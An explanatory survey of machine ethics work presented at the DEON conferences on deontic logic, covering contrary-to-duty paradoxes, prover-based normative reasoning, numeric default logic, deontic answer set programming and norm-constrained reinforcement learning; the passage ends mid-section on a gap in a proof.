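# Machine ethics at the DEON conferences on deontic logic

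## What is DEON, and how did machine ethics enter its programme?

DEON is a series of conferences on deontic logic, the logic of what is obligatory, permitted or forbidden. It began in 1991 and now takes place every two years. Most of the logicians, computer scientists, philosophers, linguists and lawyers who attend work on questions with no direct connection to machines, such as what "ought" means in English, how rights relate to duties, or what follows when two duties conflict. Machine ethics is the attempt to build machines that take moral considerations into account in their decisions. Deontic logic is relevant because a machine that is to respect norms (statements of what is obligatory, permitted or forbidden, often under a condition) has to work out what those norms require in the situation at hand, and deontic logicians know a good deal about how such reasoning goes wrong.

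### Standard deontic logic

Deontic logicians usually write O*p* for "it ought to be the case that *p*", P*p* for "it is permitted that *p*" and F*p* for "it is forbidden that *p*", according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Deontic Logic*. P and F can both be defined using O and ¬ ("not"). F*p* means O¬*p*, and P*p* means ¬O¬*p*, so an act is permitted when there is no obligation to refrain from it.

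Standard deontic logic (SDL), the basic system, explains O using possible worlds, which are complete ways things might be. Some of these worlds are ideal, meaning that everything in them is as it should be. O*p* is true when *p* holds in every ideal world, P*p* when *p* holds in at least one, and F*p* when *p* holds in none. Logicians took the idea from the logic of necessity, where "necessarily *p*" means that *p* holds in all possible worlds. Whatever is necessary is also true, a principle that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* lists among those generally assumed for necessity, but what is obligatory often fails to happen. SDL allows for such violations because the actual world need not be one of the ideal ones.

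Two principles of SDL matter for what follows:

- K: O(*p* → *q*) → (O*p* → O*q*)
- D: O*p* → ¬O¬*p*

Under K, if "if *p* then *q*" ought to be the case, and *p* ought to be the case, then *q* ought to be the case. This is obvious on the ideal-worlds reading, since any world that contains *p* and satisfies "if *p* then *q*" also contains *q*. Under D, *p* and not-*p* cannot both be obligatory, because SDL assumes that there is always at least one ideal world, and no world contains both. As a result, SDL cannot describe a real dilemma without contradiction.

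### A contrary-to-duty case

SDL gets into difficulty as soon as somebody has done something wrong. A contrary-to-duty obligation is one that takes effect when another obligation has been violated, like the duty to apologise after breaking a promise. The philosopher Roderick Chisholm showed in 1963 that sets of quite ordinary sentences with such an obligation among them resist translation into the logic. His example was a man who ought to go and help his neighbours. Benzmüller and Parent (2018), in *First Experiments with a Flexible Infrastructure for Normative Reasoning*, built a version out of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's data protection law. Let *l* stand for "the company processed the data lawfully" and *e* for "the company erases the data". There are four premises:

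1. The company ought to process the data lawfully: O*l*.
2. It ought to be that if the company processed the data lawfully, it does not erase them: O(*l* → ¬*e*).
3. If the company processed the data unlawfully, it ought to erase them: ¬*l* → O*e*.
4. The company processed the data unlawfully: ¬*l*.

The duty to process lawfully and the duty to erase after unlawful processing both come from the GDPR. The duty to keep lawfully processed data comes from another source, such as a contract with the customer. The last premise is a fact about what happened. A compliance officer could readily accept all four premises.

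By K, O(*l* → ¬*e*) implies O*l* → O¬*e*. Since O*l* is a premise, O¬*e* follows, which means the company ought not to erase the data. But ¬*l* → O*e* and ¬*l* together give O*e* by ordinary logic, which means the company ought to erase the data. By D, O*e* excludes O¬*e*, so the premises contradict each other.

In classical logic, any statement follows from a contradiction. To illustrate this, Benzmüller and Parent added to their computer encoding an unrelated proposition, that someone kills the boss, and ran several automated theorem provers on the result. The provers derived an obligation to erase the data, an obligation not to erase them, and an obligation to kill the boss.

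Rewriting the conditionals does not help much. If the duty to erase takes the same form as the duty to keep, O(¬*l* → *e*), the contradiction disappears, but the instruction to erase, O*e*, can no longer be derived in SDL from ¬*l* and O(¬*l* → *e*). The premise also becomes redundant, because *l* is true in every ideal world, so "if not *l*, then *e*" holds there trivially, as would "if not *l*, then sell the data". If instead the duty to keep takes the form *l* → O¬*e*, it follows simply from *l* being false, and the contract with the customer adds nothing. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox* describes a general pattern in systems like SDL, in which the translations tend to be inconsistent or to lose some other feature that the original sentences plainly have, such as their independence of one another.

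The problem arises because SDL has a single standard of ideality. In every ideal world the company processed the data lawfully and kept them, so those worlds contain no information about what it should do after processing data unlawfully. A human lawyer fills this gap without noticing. The gap is serious for a machine because violations are routine, whether by the machine itself, its users or whoever handled the data before, and it most needs guidance right after one. A program that reasons in SDL would then have either no usable instruction or every instruction at once. Benzmüller and Parent conclude that such a reasoner "may easily turn into a dangerously irrational entity".

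The usual repair is a dyadic deontic logic, which has a two-place operator O(*q* | *p*), "*q* ought to be the case given *p*", and so can evaluate a duty relative to circumstances that are already less than ideal. Benzmüller and Parent kept their four premises and replaced SDL with a dyadic logic due to Carmo and Jones. The software then found the premises consistent. The provers derived the duty to erase, a search for counterexamples refuted the supposed duty to keep, and the duty to kill the boss no longer followed. K does not hold without restriction in this logic, so the step from O*l* and O(*l* → ¬*e*) to O¬*e* fails, which blocks the paradox. Benzmüller and Parent say that their encoding leaves out most of the structure of the regulation, and the effects it displays were already well known to specialists. Their new contribution was to reproduce these effects in a running system, where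 one can change the logic and see how the conclusions change.

The work this group presented at DEON that year was more theoretical. In *A Dyadic Deontic Logic in HOL*, Benzmüller, Farjami and Parent (2018) translated Carmo and Jones's dyadic logic into classical higher-order logic, the language of the provers. They proved that the translation is sound and complete, so the provers derive exactly what follows in the dyadic logic. The paper won the conference's best paper award. *Designing Normative Theories for Ethical and Legal Reasoning* (2019) used the data protection case again, as a case study.

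### Agency and exceptions

Two further tools appear regularly at DEON. One is stit logic, short for "sees to it that", which adds agents. In SDL, O*p* means that *p* ought to be the case, whoever brings it about. The models of stit logic are trees of time that branch towards different futures. At each moment an agent can choose between several actions, each of which rules out some futures and leaves others open. The agent sees to it that *p* if *p* comes true in every future that the chosen action leaves open (many versions also require that *p* was not going to happen anyway). Stit logic can therefore distinguish "the data ought to be gone" from "this system ought to erase the data", as any account of responsibility must.

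A defeasible rule holds by default, but an exception or a stronger rule can override it. For example, "erase unlawfully processed data" might give way when a court needs the data as evidence. A reasoner that had concluded "erase" withdraws that conclusion when it learns of the court case. Classical logic does not allow this, because new premises never remove a conclusion. Exceptions differ from violations, and a designer who confuses them will build a machine that takes its own violation of a duty as a reason the duty does not apply. When an exception applies, the duty lapses and nobody has done wrong, whereas a violated duty was still in force, and a contrary-to-duty obligation may now follow.

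### From computer science workshops to responsible AI

The first DEON met in Amsterdam in December 1991. Its initiators were mostly computer scientists, according to the Vienna Center for Logic and Algorithms' *Call for Bids* (2025), an invitation to host the next edition. The proceedings' titles also reflect this origin: most volumes up to 2012 are titled *Deontic Logic in Computer Science*, and *Deontic Logic and Normative Systems* became the fixed name only in 2014, according to *International Conference on Deontic Logic and Normative Systems (DEON)*, a page of the computer science bibliography dblp. Later calls for papers still repeat topics that reflect the original purpose, such as integrity constraints for databases and the management of bureaucratic processes.

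The same recurring list includes norm-governed multi-agent systems, the older route by which artificial agents came into DEON. A multi-agent system consists of several programs, sometimes with people among them, that act in a shared environment. It is norm-governed when its designers specify what the agents may and must do but leave them able to disobey. The 2006 conference in Utrecht published its papers as *Deontic Logic and Artificial Normative Systems*. In that volume, *The Deontic Component of Action Language nC+* (Sergot and Craven 2006) is about a formal language for describing how actions change a system's state, with a deontic part for marking which states and transitions are acceptable. The 2008 conference in Luxembourg overlapped with a workshop devoted to norms in multi-agent systems, and Marek Sergot returned to the subject at the 2010 conference in Fiesole.

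This was not yet machine ethics, because the norms in such a system are whatever its designer chooses, like access rights or traffic rules, regardless of their moral standing. But it accustomed part of the community to thinking of a norm as something a program represents, follows or breaks.

Each recent edition has also had a special theme, and for some years these were on other subjects. PhilEvents' *Deontic Logic and Social Choice (DEON 2012)* lists the 2012 conference under collective decision-making, and ILLC's *News and Events* announced a special focus for 2014 on deontic language ("must", "may", "ought") in natural languages. Machine ethics entered the programme by name in 2018, when the conference returned to Utrecht with the theme "Deontic reasoning for responsible AI". The organisers wrote in DEON 2018's *Call for papers* that the recent successes of AI had opened "a new and important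 application area for deontic logic". They divided this area into proving things about artificial agents from outside, for instance that a design satisfies some condition of responsibility, and the agents' own decisions, where they used the term "machine ethics". The suggested topics included moral decision making, awareness of norms, explainability, degrees of responsibility, and ways of making ethical theories executable by a computer.

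The invited talks followed this lead only slightly. DEON 2018's *Programme* lists four keynotes: Sergot on defeasible conditional imperatives, Melissa Fusco on free choice and agency, Olivier Roy on deontic logic and game theory, and Christoph Benzmüller on a flexible infrastructure for normative reasoning. Judging by their titles, three were about general logic, and Benzmüller's was about software for reasoning with norms.

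The pandemic delayed the next edition from 2020 to 2021 and moved it online. Its theme, "Norms in Social Perspective", covered how groups and networks adopt norms and how people use normative language with one another. Liu, Marra and colleagues (2021) collected 25 papers in *Deontic Logic and Normative Systems*, and none of the papers or the four keynotes has AI or machines in its title.

### A complaint, and a change in the programme

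The 2023 conference, at Trois-Rivières in Quebec, had the theme "Theoretical and technical limitations of automated behavior". PhilEvents' *CFP* lists the usual topics without explaining the theme, but Maranhão, Peterson and colleagues (2023) explain it in the proceedings, *Deontic Logic and Normative Systems*. They observe that treating AI as if it were human has led some scholars to want machines that make better ethical choices than people do. Some obstacles to this are familiar, they write, such as incompatible ethical theories and computation time. Others, including the deontic paradoxes and conflicts between obligations, "seem to have been overlooked in the machine ethics literature", although they bear on whether a truly autonomous ethical machine is possible.

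The data protection case shows why a deontic logician would say this. Four harmless sentences are enough to break a reasoner whose designer does not know Chisholm's paradox. As a claim about machine ethics as a whole, though, it is an impression, since the preface does not survey that literature. The charge can also apply only to systems that reason with explicit norms.

Only one of the volume's 17 full papers, Joris Graff's on numeric default logic, mentions ethical AI in its title. Ten of the papers were given as talks and seven as posters. (The dblp list for that year, *16th DEON 2023*, has only 16 because it leaves out a paper by Ilaria Canavotto on inconsistent precedents.) The keynotes came somewhat closer to the theme. John Horty presented joint work with Canavotto on designing a machine that could do the everyday normative reasoning a robotic assistant would need for simple tasks.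 Marina De Vos described a language for modelling norms in systems that combine people and software, and used it to check whether business processes comply with parts of the GDPR. The other three keynote speakers dealt with permission, a puzzle about "ought", and rights.

DEON 2025, held in Vienna from 1 to 3 July, had the special theme "Normative AI". The organisers defined the field's aim as ensuring that AI systems make morally, legally and socially acceptable decisions. They asked for work that joins symbolic methods, which use explicit rules and logic, to sub-symbolic ones, such as neural networks and other systems that learn from data. The programme had a session of three papers on reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to maximise a numerical reward, and a session of two papers on AI systems. dblp's *17th DEON 2025* lists all five among its 20 full papers,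 along with 11 extended abstracts. Natasha Alechina gave one of the three keynotes, on norms and reinforcement learning, and Matthias Scheutz gave a tutorial on designing agents that follow norms.

Counted by title, the relevant papers rose from none of 25 in 2021 to one of 17 in 2023 and four of 20 in 2025. The figure of five for 2025 counts papers by session, so it is not directly comparable with the 2023 figure. It includes a paper on the tool deolingo, from the session on AI systems, whose title mentions only a technique of logic programming and deontic reasoning. Titles are a crude guide. "Rights and Practical Reasoning in Deontic Logic" (2023) sets out to bring AI's way of modelling practical reasoning into the field, but it is not counted. The numbers are also small enough for a few submissions to change the trend. Still, the choice of titles can hardly explain a whole session on learning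 agents in 2025. Three quarters of that year's full papers were outside that session and the one on AI systems, and many of them covered the field's traditional subjects: the semantics of conditional obligation, permission, reasons, and conflicts between norms.

Hosts have a large say in a conference's theme, so the themes are weaker evidence of where the field is heading than they may seem. In the *Call for Bids* for 2027, prospective hosts were asked to propose a theme as well as a venue and a budget. The 2023 conference grew out of a research project shared by Clayton Peterson, who chaired the local committee, and Leendert van der Torre of the University of Luxembourg.

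Zhejiang University in Hangzhou won the bid to host DEON 2027, the first in Asia, from 29 June to 1 July. The theme is "Normativity under Uncertainty". The organisers write in PhilEvents' *18th International Conference on Deontic Logic and Normative Systems* that agents must often deliberate without being sure of the facts, the norms in force, the consequences of their actions or the reliability of their sources. They ask what becomes of obligation, permission, responsibility and blame once logicians stop assuming full information. AI is not part of the theme, though multi-agent systems, explainability and trustworthy systems remain on the list of topics. The organisers scheduled the full call for papers for November 2026 and the paper deadline for 12 March 2027.

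## How have DEON authors encoded moral reasoning for machines?

A designer who gives up standard deontic logic because of cases like the data protection example can choose from many replacements, and deontic logicians disagree about which is best. Christoph Benzmüller's DEON 2018 keynote, "A Flexible Infrastructure for Normative Reasoning", is part of a project that lets designers postpone the choice. In *A Deontic Logic Reasoning Infrastructure* (2018), published outside DEON, Benzmüller, Parent and van der Torre expect the search for a single best deontic logic to stay open for a long time, so they want software that lets users swap logics and compare the results.

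### One prover for many logics

Their method is to write the definition of a deontic logic in the language of an existing theorem prover. That language is higher-order logic, which can quantify over predicates and functions as well as over individuals. It uses the sign λ to name functions, so that λ*x*.*x*+1 is the function that adds one to its input. In the translation a proposition becomes a function from possible worlds to truth values, and φ*v* means that φ is true at world *v*. If R*wv* means that *v* is ideal by the standards of *w*, the obligation operator of SDL is

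O = λφ. λ*w*. ∀*v* (R*wv* → φ*v*)

Given a proposition φ and a world *w*, this function returns "true" when φ holds in every world that is ideal by the standards of *w*. The principle K then follows without further assumptions. To get D, the designer adds the assumption that every world has at least one ideal world. The prover needs no new code, and the user can still type O*p* while the software unfolds the definition automatically.

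Changing the logic means changing the definition. *Designing Normative Theories for Ethical and Legal Reasoning* works through a dyadic logic due to Lennart Åqvist, called system E, which ranks worlds from better to worse. Here O(ψ | φ) is true when ψ holds in all the best worlds in which φ holds. A world counts as best if it is at least as good as every other φ-world. Suppose the four possible outcomes in the data protection case rank as follows, from best to worst:

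1. lawful processing, data kept
2. lawful processing, data erased
3. unlawful processing, data erased
4. unlawful processing, data kept

The best outcome overall is lawful, so the company ought to process data lawfully. In the best lawful outcome it keeps the data, and in the best unlawful outcome it erases them. All three duties therefore hold at once. The company also has an unconditional duty to keep the data, but system E has no rule that carries this duty over to the unlawful case, so no contradiction arises.

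But System E places no conditions on the ranking. If a designer leaves the ranking incomplete, so that no unlawful outcome is at least as good as all the others, there are no best unlawful outcomes. Every obligation conditional on unlawful processing then holds trivially, again including the duty to kill the boss. A designer has to add an assumption that rules this out.

The project also tested input/output logic, which does not use ideal worlds. This logic represents norms as pairs (*a*, *b*), read "if *a*, then *b*", and uses them to take facts as input and produce obligations as output. Benzmüller and colleagues encoded the data protection norms in this form, entered the fact of unlawful processing, and ran three queries in Isabelle/HOL, a proof assistant that can call on several automatic provers. Two provers confirmed within a few milliseconds that the company ought to erase the data.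 The correct answer to the other two queries was no, and a tool that searches for counterexamples found one for each. The encoding was an approximation because it let an obligation depend on at most three facts at a time.

The example has only a handful of premises, so it is a weak test of moral reasoning. Stronger evidence for the general technique comes from the prover LEO-II, which used the same kind of embedding to find a previously unnoticed inconsistency in Kurt Gödel's argument for the existence of God.

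LogiKEy, the method that Benzmüller, Parent and van der Torre built on these experiments, has three layers. L1 contains the deontic logics, L2 contains ethical or legal theories written in one of them, and L3 contains applications and test cases. When a test case yields an absurd duty, the designer can revise the theory at L2 or replace the logic at L1. By 2019, L1 included SDL, the dyadic logics of Åqvist and of Carmo and Jones, and first versions of two input/output logics. The largest case study at L2 formalised the philosopher Alan Gewirth's argument that every agent must grant others the same basic rights it claims, or else contradict itself. The project had to extend a dyadic logic with higher-order quantifiers to formalise this argument, which is some evidence that the method can go beyond toy examples.

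Its designers envision an ethical reasoner that vets the actions of another AI system. A planner proposes an action, and the reasoner checks it against the theories at L2 and returns a verdict with an explanation before the action is carried out. The planner may be a neural network, since the reasoner checks only its proposals. Higher-order logic is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can settle every question in it, so a prover may search forever. *Designing Normative Theories for Ethical and Legal Reasoning* argues that many problems translate into decidable fragments, and that undecidability rarely got in the way in the case studies. This is a good answer for a researcher, who can wait or rephrase the question, but a weaker one for a reasoner in operation, because when the prover runs out of time the system must either block the action or let it through unchecked.

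### Weighing reasons with numbers

LogiKEy leaves the content of the moral theory to its users. Joris Graff's "Numeric Default Logic as a Framework for Ethical AI", in the DEON 2023 proceedings edited by Maranhão and colleagues, starts instead from what he takes to be common features of everyday moral thinking. People recognise several moral values, let one principle override another, and allow small considerations to add up. They also use reasons in different roles, which Graff classifies by adapting a distinction from the philosopher Jonathan Dancy. A favourer is a reason for doing something, such as having promised to do it. An intensifier makes that reason stronger, as when the promise was to a loyal friend, and an attenuator makes it weaker. A disabler removes the reason altogether, as when the friend has released me from the promise.

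John Horty had already modelled most of this with defeasible rules, which he calls defaults. Some of his defaults rank other defaults or switch them off. But his logic doesn't add harms together, so a promise that outweighs one friend's disappointment and also outweighs another's will outweigh both combined. A designer can add a special rule for the pair, but ten such harms have 1,013 combinations of two or more, and each might need its own rule.

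Graff replaces the list of rules with a graph. It has one node for each proposition and one for each default, and arrows that run from premises to defaults and from defaults to conclusions. Every node and every arrow carries a number. If *n*ᵢ are the nodes that feed into a given node and *c*ᵢ the arrows from them, the values are

- for a proposition P: V(P) = *g*(Σ V(*n*ᵢ)·V(*c*ᵢ))
- for a default δ: V(δ) = *g*(Π V(*n*ᵢ)·V(*c*ᵢ))

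where *g* is a function the designer picks for each node. Reasons for and against a conclusion add up, so propositions take a sum. Intensifiers, attenuators and disablers scale a reason up, down or to zero, so defaults take a product. The system concludes P if the sum for P, before *g* is applied, lies above a positive threshold, and not-P if it lies below a negative one. In between it concludes neither.

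Graff's example is a self-driving car that cannot brake in time for two pedestrians who have crossed on red. Steering into the guardrail would save them and injure the passenger. Harm to the passenger is a reason of strength −1.0 for steering, and harm to the pedestrians a reason of strength 1.0. Two attenuators apply. Since there are two pedestrians and one passenger, the passenger's harm counts for only 0.8 of its full strength, and because the pedestrians broke a traffic rule, theirs counts for only 0.4:

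- passenger: −1.0 × 0.8 = −0.8
- pedestrians: 1.0 × 0.4 = 0.4
- total for steering: −0.8 + 0.4 = −0.4

The car should not steer. Graff calls the rule about traffic violations controversial and uses it only to show how an attenuator works. But without the violation, the pedestrians' reason returns to 1.0, the total becomes 0.2, and the car should steer. The designer gave the violation a weight of 0.69, which produces the factor of 0.4. With any weight below 0.20, the car should also steer.

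In Horty's version, the same case has two acceptable sets of conclusions, one with steering and one without, until someone ranks the two attenuating rules. Graff's graph always gives a single set, and he gets the other answer by changing the numbers. The choice of weights therefore settles the dilemma, and a user can't see it in the output. A wide gap between the two thresholds would make it partly visible again, since near-ties would then yield no conclusion.

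The strengths of reasons can now be added together, so two disappointed friends need no special rule. If the promise has a strength of 1.0 and each friend's disappointment has a strength of −0.6, the total with one disappointed friend is 0.4 and the promise outweighs the disappointment. With two, the total is −0.2 and the promise is outweighed. Graff also reports a proof that his graphs can reproduce the ordinary conclusions of Horty's logic for a restricted class of theories, though he omits the details for lack of space.

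Graff's graphs cannot contain loops, so two incompatible actions cannot count against each other in the natural way, and the premises of a rule cannot be negative or compound. Contrary-to-duty obligations also have no straightforward model, as Graff acknowledges, and this is a serious gap in a framework for ethical AI. Graff suggests that the numbers measure an act's "degree of rightness", an idealised form of feeling strongly or only somewhat obliged. This makes the output intelligible but gives a designer no way to find out whether a traffic violation deserves 0.69 or 0.19.

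### Deontic rules for an existing solver

In answer set programming, a programmer writes rules and a solver finds the sets of statements, called answer sets, that the rules support. Engineers use it for train timetables, hospital schedules and other problems with many interlocking constraints. *deolingo* (Cabalar and Moar, 2025) adds obligation, prohibition and permission to clingo, a popular solver of this kind, so that existing applications could include norms without being rewritten. It uses the logic from *Deontic Equilibrium Logic with eXplicit negation* (Cabalar, Ciabattoni and van der Torre, 2023), a paper from outside the DEON series. Cabalar also taught a tutorial on the approach the day before DEON 2025 opened, according to the conference programme.

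The language has two negations. "Not *p*" means that there is no evidence for *p*, and ¬*p* means that *p* is definitely false. This lets a program distinguish an act that no rule forbids from one that a rule expressly permits. Cabalar and Moar illustrate it with an old example by Henry Prakken and Marek Sergot about the rules for holiday cottages. In simplified notation, with the arrow read as "if":

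1. F*fence* ← not P*fence* (fences are forbidden unless expressly permitted)
2. O*white* ← F*fence*, *fence* (if there is a forbidden fence, it must be white)
3. P*fence* ← *sea* (a cottage by the sea may have a fence)
4. *fence* ← *white* (a white fence is a fence)
5. O*fence* ← O*white* (whoever must have a white fence must have a fence)
6. *sea*
7. *fence*

The solver returns one answer set, which contains the two facts and an express permission for the fence but no obligations or violations. If the program is annotated, the software also prints in ordinary English that a fence is permitted because the cottage is by the sea.

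Deleting line 6 turns the exception into a violation. Nothing now permits the fence, so line 1 forbids it. Since there is a fence, line 2 requires it to be white, and line 5 then makes a fence obligatory. The fence is now both forbidden and obligatory, which is a contradiction under principle D of SDL. The logic behind deolingo has a weaker principle that excludes such a pair only when it is unknown whether *p* is true. Here the fence is known to exist, so the logic allows both. The owner has broken the prohibition, and the fence must still be white.

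This works well after a violation but helps less with a choice still to be made. If one rule makes an act obligatory and another forbids it, and nobody has acted yet, there is no answer set and the solver reports only that the program is unsatisfiable. An agent deciding what to do is often in that position. Cabalar and Moar provide a diagnostic mode that identifies the act the rules conflict over, which makes it easier to find the mistake in a large rule set. If the conflict is a real dilemma, though, someone still has to add an exception or a priority.

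### The objection from particularism

All of these systems need somebody to write the rules, but moral particularists doubt that morality has rules of the right kind. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism*, the most extreme version of this view is that there are no defensible moral principles. A more cautious version is that there may be some, but good moral judgement does not depend on them.

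The usual argument for particularism starts from holism about reasons, the view that a feature which counts for an act in one case may count against it in another. Pleasure normally counts in an act's favour, but a torturer's pleasure makes the torture worse. Similarly, in the data protection case, the fact that an act would erase a customer's data counts against it after lawful processing and in favour of it after unlawful processing. Horty had argued that holism does not establish particularism, since a fixed set of default rules can produce the same variation. Xavier Parent's journal article *Moral particularism in the light of deontic logic* (2011) strengthens the point by showing that contrary-to-duty obligations are a source of holism distinct from conflicts between duties.

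Graff addressed the issue at DEON 2025 in "Is Moral Particularism a Problem for Rule-Based Artificial Normative Systems?", and his 2023 numeric logic already provides much of what a defender of rules would need. The logic easily handles some variation in how much a consideration matters. For example, a promise matters more when it was made to a loyal friend, which the logic can represent with an intensifier, and not at all once the friend has waived it, which it can represent with a disabler.

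Completely reversing a reason is harder, because attenuators, intensifiers and disablers multiply it by zero or a positive number, so they cannot turn a reason for an act into a reason against it. A designer could disable the rule that pleasure counts in favour of an act and add a rule that pleasure in cruelty counts against it. Because premises must be simple, "pleasure in cruelty" would have to be a new basic proposition. Alternatively, the general definition lets the designer choose a function that multiplies by −1 when cruelty is present. Either way, a fixed set of rules reproduces the reversal, so holism by itself does not defeat the approach.

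A particularist can accept all this and still ask how long the list of reversals is. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism* describes the particularist view as being that exceptions are common and exceptions to exceptions are not unusual. Every repair so far depended on a designer who had already noticed that cruelty matters. If new cases keep bringing up features that nobody listed, the rules will be wrong in those cases, and the machine will have no sign that anything is missing. Default logic can therefore represent any exception the designer knows about, but it cannot show that the list is complete.

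Graff concedes much of this objection in his dissertation, *Decision-makers without Reasons* (2026). He argues that AI systems lack the uncodified skill of seeing which features of a situation are morally relevant, so nobody can trust them to respond well across a wide range of situations. He thinks they may be able to do so in limited domains, and offers numeric default logic as a contribution to systems of that kind. This restriction fits the objection well, since a list of exceptions has some chance of being complete in a narrow domain. His claim that AI systems lack the skill is more open to dispute, because a trained network also picks out features that nobody wrote down. Graff needs a further reason why such learning falls short of moral perception.

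The dissertation goes further and denies that present or foreseeable AI systems have moral reasons of their own, because they do not share in what Ludwig Wittgenstein called a form of life. Graff also holds that explaining a system's output by the reasons that moved it is misleading. This is compatible with his 2023 paper, which recommends default graphs partly because people can read them in terms of reasons. The graph for the car lists considerations for and against steering, such as the harm to the passenger, and can justify the decision to a bystander without implying that the car cared about anyone.

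### Responsibility after the fact

When a machine does act wrongly, the question of blame arises. Jan Broersen, who supervised Graff's dissertation, addressed the logic of such judgements at DEON 2025 in a paper that dblp lists as "Reconsidering the Formalisation of Backward Looking Responsibility". Backward-looking responsibility is responsibility for something that has already happened, while forward-looking responsibility is the task of seeing to it that something happens or does not. Broersen had co-written an earlier account of the backward-looking kind, *A Stit Logic of Responsibility* (Ramírez Abarca and Broersen, 2022), for a conference on multi-agent systems. That paper extended stit logic with operators for knowledge, belief, obligation and intention, and used them to define several modes of responsibility.

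The extra operators are needed because agency alone doesn't distinguish carelessness from sabotage. A careless engineer and a saboteur may make the same choice and lose a customer's file as a result. In stit logic, both agents saw to it that the file disappeared, and they differ only in what they knew and intended.

In other cases the stit condition is too strict. Suppose a system will erase a file unless an engineer or a monitoring program objects, and neither does. Neither one's silence guaranteed the loss, because the other could still have objected. So neither of them saw to it that the file disappeared, although together they did. Many people would still blame the engineer, who could have prevented the loss, so a definition of blame has to consider what an agent could have prevented as well as what it guaranteed. Blaming the program also requires deciding what "knew" and "intended" mean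 for a program. A designer who can't answer that can still use the logic to show that the program broke a rule, but not that it is to blame.

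## How can a learning agent be held to deontic constraints?

The systems described so far work out what a given set of rules requires. A reinforcement learning agent does not do this, so a designer who wants it to respect a norm must change its rewards or restrict its actions. Natasha Alechina addressed this problem in her DEON 2025 keynote, "Norms and Reinforcement Learning", as did the speakers in the session that followed.

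The usual model of such an agent's world is a Markov decision process (MDP). It has a set of states, a set of actions, a probability T(*s*, *a*, *s′*) that action *a* in state *s* leads to state *s′*, and a reward for entering each state. A policy π tells the agent which action to take in each state. The value of a policy from state *s* is the total reward the agent can expect, with later rewards counting for less:

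V(π, *s*) = E[*r*₀ + γ*r*₁ + γ²*r*₂ + …]

Here *r*ₜ is the reward after *t* steps, E is the average over random outcomes, and γ is a number between 0 and 1. Ordinary reinforcement learning looks only for the policy with the highest value. A tram that earns reward for carrying passengers and arriving on time will break the speed limit whenever doing so increases the policy's value.

### Blocking forbidden actions

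Alechina sought a policy under which every run of the agent complies with the norm. She represented the norm as a Mealy machine, a simple automaton that moves between a finite number of states and produces an output at each step, here the set of actions that would not violate the norm at that point. For example, a rule might allow a program to erase a file only after backing it up. The machine starts in a state where the output includes every action except erasing. When the program backs up the file, the machine moves to a state where the output also includes erasing. The agent chooses only from these actions, both in training and after deployment, so it never has to break the norm to learn it.

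Earlier methods built such machines from specifications in logics that describe a single sequence of events. Alechina presented a method that starts from a richer logic, which can also describe what groups of agents can bring about, and that generates minimum-cost norms for systems with several agents. However, compliance in every run is a demanding standard where chance plays a part, because a strict machine has no actions left to list if every available action might lead to a violation.

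Matthias Scheutz gave a wider classification of such methods in his tutorial the day before, "How to Design Norm-Following Agents". Implicit norm-followers learn to behave as the norms require without representing them, while explicit norm-followers represent norms in a logic and consult them when choosing an action. Scheutz concentrated on hybrids, which have formal norms but learn how to obey them. His paper with Daniel Little in the reinforcement learning session, "Using Simple Deontic Constraints for Fast Norm-Conforming Reinforcement Learning", belongs with the hybrids, judging by its title. Simple constraints are attractive for a learning agent because it can check a rule like "never erase in this state" by looking it up, whereas a norm about the probability of some future event requires a calculation over all the states that might follow.

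### A norm with a probability threshold

*Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Makarova and Abbas, 2025) addresses norms of this harder kind. Makarova and Abbas imagine a home care robot that reminds someone to take their medication, helps them in and out of the shower and makes breakfast. The reward encodes this mission, for instance by being higher when the robot finishes sooner. The norms limit how the robot may carry out the mission. Medication should follow breakfast except on fasting days, and the person may linger over their coffee. A single reward that balances all of this correctly is hard to design, so Makarova and Abbas keep the mission and the norms separate.

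They express the norm as an obligation in a probabilistic stit logic, which Shea-Blymyer and Abbas had developed outside DEON. What the agent ought to see to is a statement about the future with a probability attached, such as

P≥λ(Φ U Ψ)

This means that, with probability at least λ, Φ holds until Ψ comes true. If Φ is "no hazard" and Ψ is "at the goal", the robot must have at least that chance of reaching the goal without meeting a hazard first. Let *x*(π, *s*) be the probability of success from state *s* under policy π, and let *s*₀ be the state in which the agent starts. The problem is then to

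maximise V(π, *s*₀) over all policies π for which *x*(π, *s*₀) ≥ λ

Their algorithm adapts a standard method called policy improvement, which begins with some policy and changes the action at one state at a time:

1. Find any policy that satisfies the norm.
2. At a state *s*, calculate the value of the current policy and the success probability *x*(*s′*) from every state *s′*.
3. For each action *a* available at *s*, calculate Y(*s*, *a*) = Σ T(*s*, *a*, *s′*)·*x*(*s′*), the probability of success after taking *a*.
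4. Keep the actions for which Y(*s*, *a*) ≥ λ. If success is impossible from *s* whatever the agent does, keep them all.
5. Among the actions kept, find the one with the highest value, and switch to it if it improves on the current one.
6. Go on to the next state, and stop when a full round changes nothing.

Makarova and Abbas state a theorem that this greedy version always terminates, and that the resulting policy satisfies the norm and is locally optimal. Locally optimal means that no change at a single state would raise the value without breaking the norm.

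In their four-state example, the agent must have a probability of at least 0.4 of eventually reaching state *s*₃. The initial policy has a value of 69.98 and reaches *s*₃ with probability 0.44. The algorithm changes the action at *s*₁, which raises the value to 70.39, and then the action at *s*₂, which raises it to 71.05 and makes reaching *s*₃ certain. Makarova and Abbas checked every possible policy and confirmed that this one is the best. Complying with a norm can also lower the value the agent achieves. If the agent in the same MDP must instead have a probability of at least 0.56 of reaching *s*₂ without passing through *s*₃, the best permitted policy is the initial policy from the first run, with a value of only 69.98.

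The larger example has six states and models a robot on a grid. The greedy version starts with a policy worth 14.64 and stops at one worth 26.03, although the best permitted policy is worth 78.71. The initial policy is only one change away from the best one, but the algorithm reaches another state first and makes a change there that brings a smaller gain. The new policy is two changes away from the best one, and the algorithm accepts neither change when it is made alone.

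A variant with exploration picks a permitted action at random with probability ε and adopts it even if the value falls. This lets it escape such dead ends, most reliably when ε is between 0.1 and 0.4. Under a stricter norm, which requires a 0.85 probability of reaching a goal without entering a hazard, the best setting found the optimum in 42 of 100 runs, a modest rate for a problem with six states.

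### A gap in the proof

The theorem requires every change to the policy to preserve the norm, and the proof fails to show this. Makarova and Abbas argue that each new policy still satisfies the norm because the algorithm considers only actions with a high enough success probability. But the algorithm checks that probability at the state where it changes the action, while the norm concerns the probability at the start.

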